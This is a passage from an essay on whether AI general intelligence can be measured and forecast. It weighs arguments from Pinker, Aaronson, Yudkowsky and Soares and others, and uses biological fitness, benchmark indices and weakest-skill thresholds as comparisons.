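Some comparisons give the same result under almost any sensible weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure, and that general intelligence comes in degrees, relative to the goals and environments we are interested in.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar example in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea's surface. The falcon would drown in the sea and the whale can't fly, but humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in machines they built. We could rank the falcon above humans for generality only if we ignored almost everything except unaided flight.

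Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature theory of generality and that they can't say how to quantify environments. They suggest asking how much a system can learn instead of how much it knows. Suppose Alice has memorised the routes she drives each week, while Beth has studied a map of the town. Alice may be faster on those routes, but Beth will do better when driving somewhere new. A test that used only Alice's routes would rank Alice first and poorly predict how the two would do elsewhere.

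Skills carry over between tasks that require some of the same abilities. At one extreme, according to LessWrong's wiki page *General intelligence*, a system that can drive blue cars is only a tiny step from driving red ones, while at the other, a program can play perfect noughts and crosses and do nothing else. Similarities can also be hard to see. An ancient Greek might have thought that a ship's captain and a blacksmith did completely different work, but both have to plan sequences of actions and correct their movements as they go. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that learning several tasks together can help when they share some underlying structure. How often tasks share structure is a factual question, and knowing that performance depends on the environment isn't enough to answer it.

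So far, general-purpose systems have done better than Pinker expected. In 2022 he predicted only "better and better gadgets" and said that nobody was using GPT-3 to write legal briefs, except to show off the program. Three years later, a single model, GPT-5, matched or beat professionals in more than a third of GDPval's comparisons, which included legal work.

Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that many such models are specialised inside, because they send different queries to different parts. They also cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes by concentrating on that problem. But someone who wants to know whether one product can do both legal work and programming doesn't need to know whether it uses the same parts for both.

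### Fitness as a counterexample

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a quantity cannot support forecasts if it has a value only relative to an environment. A virus variant's fitness is such a quantity, because the variant's growth depends on who is immune and how people behave. Yet a simple fitness model forecast variants' shares of infections a month ahead much better than assuming no change did, and one clear success is enough to refute the claim. Extending the trend in Epoch AI's index also gave a good forecast for eleven months, although nobody has found a uniquely correct way to weight the benchmarks.

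In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping the word "intelligence" and measuring generality. Like Goertzel's measure, generality is an average over a stated mix of tasks. But they warn that two models with the same average can be very different. One might fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. If next year's work is harder, the first model's average may rise while the second's falls. So even when the question determines the task weights, a forecaster may need to know which tasks a model fails as well as how often it fails.

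Pinker has a better reason than environment-relativity for distrusting some forecasts. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compares the general factor in human IQ scores to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines may also have better sound systems, so one rating can summarise the differences between existing cars. But the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody can extend it to find out what a "supervehicle" would be like. Pinker concludes that general intelligence in this sense is not something that "can be usefully extrapolated".

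This is a good objection to extending a rating far beyond the cars reviewers have tested, but not to using it to predict whether a car's next buyer will be satisfied.

### Forecasts that remain doubtful

Pinker's objection applies most strongly to forecasts of very high intelligence. If the top score on Epoch AI's index keeps rising by 15 points a year from 169, it will reach 300 in 2035. A model at 300 would probably get nearly full marks on every benchmark now in the index, so we could learn almost nothing from the forecast about what the model could do beyond those benchmarks.

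Aaronson argues that we can make sense of superintelligence without a scale. His example is an AI system that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours. Pinker replies that Einstein was not brilliant at everything, and that science also has to wait for experiments. If experiments took a tenth of a project's time, thinking a thousand times faster would make the whole project almost ten times faster, which is still an enormous change. Aaronson's example makes a good case that minds far more capable than ours are possible in principle, but it doesn't help us work out what index value such a mind would have.

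Forecasts about new environments are also doubtful, because abilities that correlate in one group may not correlate in another. Pinker points out that since the 1970s, simple programs have been able to recall strings of digits far better than any human. In people, this skill is part of an IQ test and correlates with many others, but those programs could not drive a car or look for a cure for cancer. The general component of yeast fitness failed to predict fitness in salt for a similar reason.

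An average score can also mislead when success depends on a system's weakest ability. Suppose a company will run a warehouse without staff once an AI system is at least 90% reliable at each of ten skills. The system is 98% reliable at nine of them, such as planning deliveries and ordering supplies, but only 20% reliable at handling fragile goods. Its average is just over 90%, but the warehouse still needs staff. If its handling of fragile goods improves by ten percentage points a year, the company will wait seven years.

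AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* similarly argues that an economy's weakest sector will hold back its long-term growth. To predict when a system will cross such a threshold, a forecaster should therefore track the necessary skill that is improving most slowly instead of the general score.

### Where fitness and intelligence differ

Fitness shows that relative quantities can support forecasts, but it has an advantage that general intelligence lacks. Biologists can express very different effects in terms of offspring. If a mutation makes a moth 10% more likely to survive to breed but reduces its eggs by 10%, its expected number of offspring falls by 1%, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. There is no similar way to calculate how much better at programming an AI system must become to make up for getting worse at law, because that depends on what its users want.

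Money can serve as a common unit for paid work, but AI changes the prices. Suppose companies spend 10% of their budgets on translation, and AI makes translation 90% cheaper. If they buy the same amount of everything as before, translation falls to about 1% of their spending. An index weighted by spending would give translation little weight, even though it is one of AI's major successes. AI as Normal Technology adds that people will move to work that AI hasn't yet automated, so "most economically valuable work" will keep changing.

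Goldfeder and colleagues give up on generality but still face this problem. They want to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, including tasks that humans can't do but that have "utility". They leave others to define utility, so anyone who uses their measure will have to decide which tasks count and how much.

Biologists also have a theory that connects fitness with change, including the formula for a type's share of the next generation. No equation predicts the capability of next year's AI model from the capability of this year's. Developers may build next year's model differently, and the index's trend changed in 2024 at about the time they introduced reasoning models. Forecasters can extend a trend, but they have no theory for predicting when it will change.

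The nearest thing to fitness in AI may be how quickly a model gains users. Goldfeder and colleagues compare competition between AI systems to natural selection, because customers abandon models that are too expensive or unreliable. If one model gained users 10% faster than another each month, we could calculate their future shares the way biologists do for two strains of bacteria. Capability would be only one cause of that growth, along with price, reliability and advertising, just as the size of prey a snake can swallow is only one cause of its fitness.

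People can also rebuild their environments far more than most organisms can, which makes intelligence less dependent on a particular environment than fitness usually is. A moth that stands out against the bark of one tree can at best fly to another, but people can bring air with them to the Moon. A test that doesn't let a system build tools or change its surroundings may therefore underestimate how many environments the system could cope with.

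People can also change the environment in which an AI system works, which makes forecasting harder. A robot that can lift only standard boxes might complete 40% of the jobs in a warehouse today. If the company persuades its suppliers to use standard boxes, the same robot might complete 95%, even though its capability hasn't changed. The environment can also hold a system back. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology gives the example of a medical researcher, who may need to run large experiments on people, and predicts that society won't let AI systems do this on their own. If so, no improvement in capability will let a system take over the researcher's whole job.
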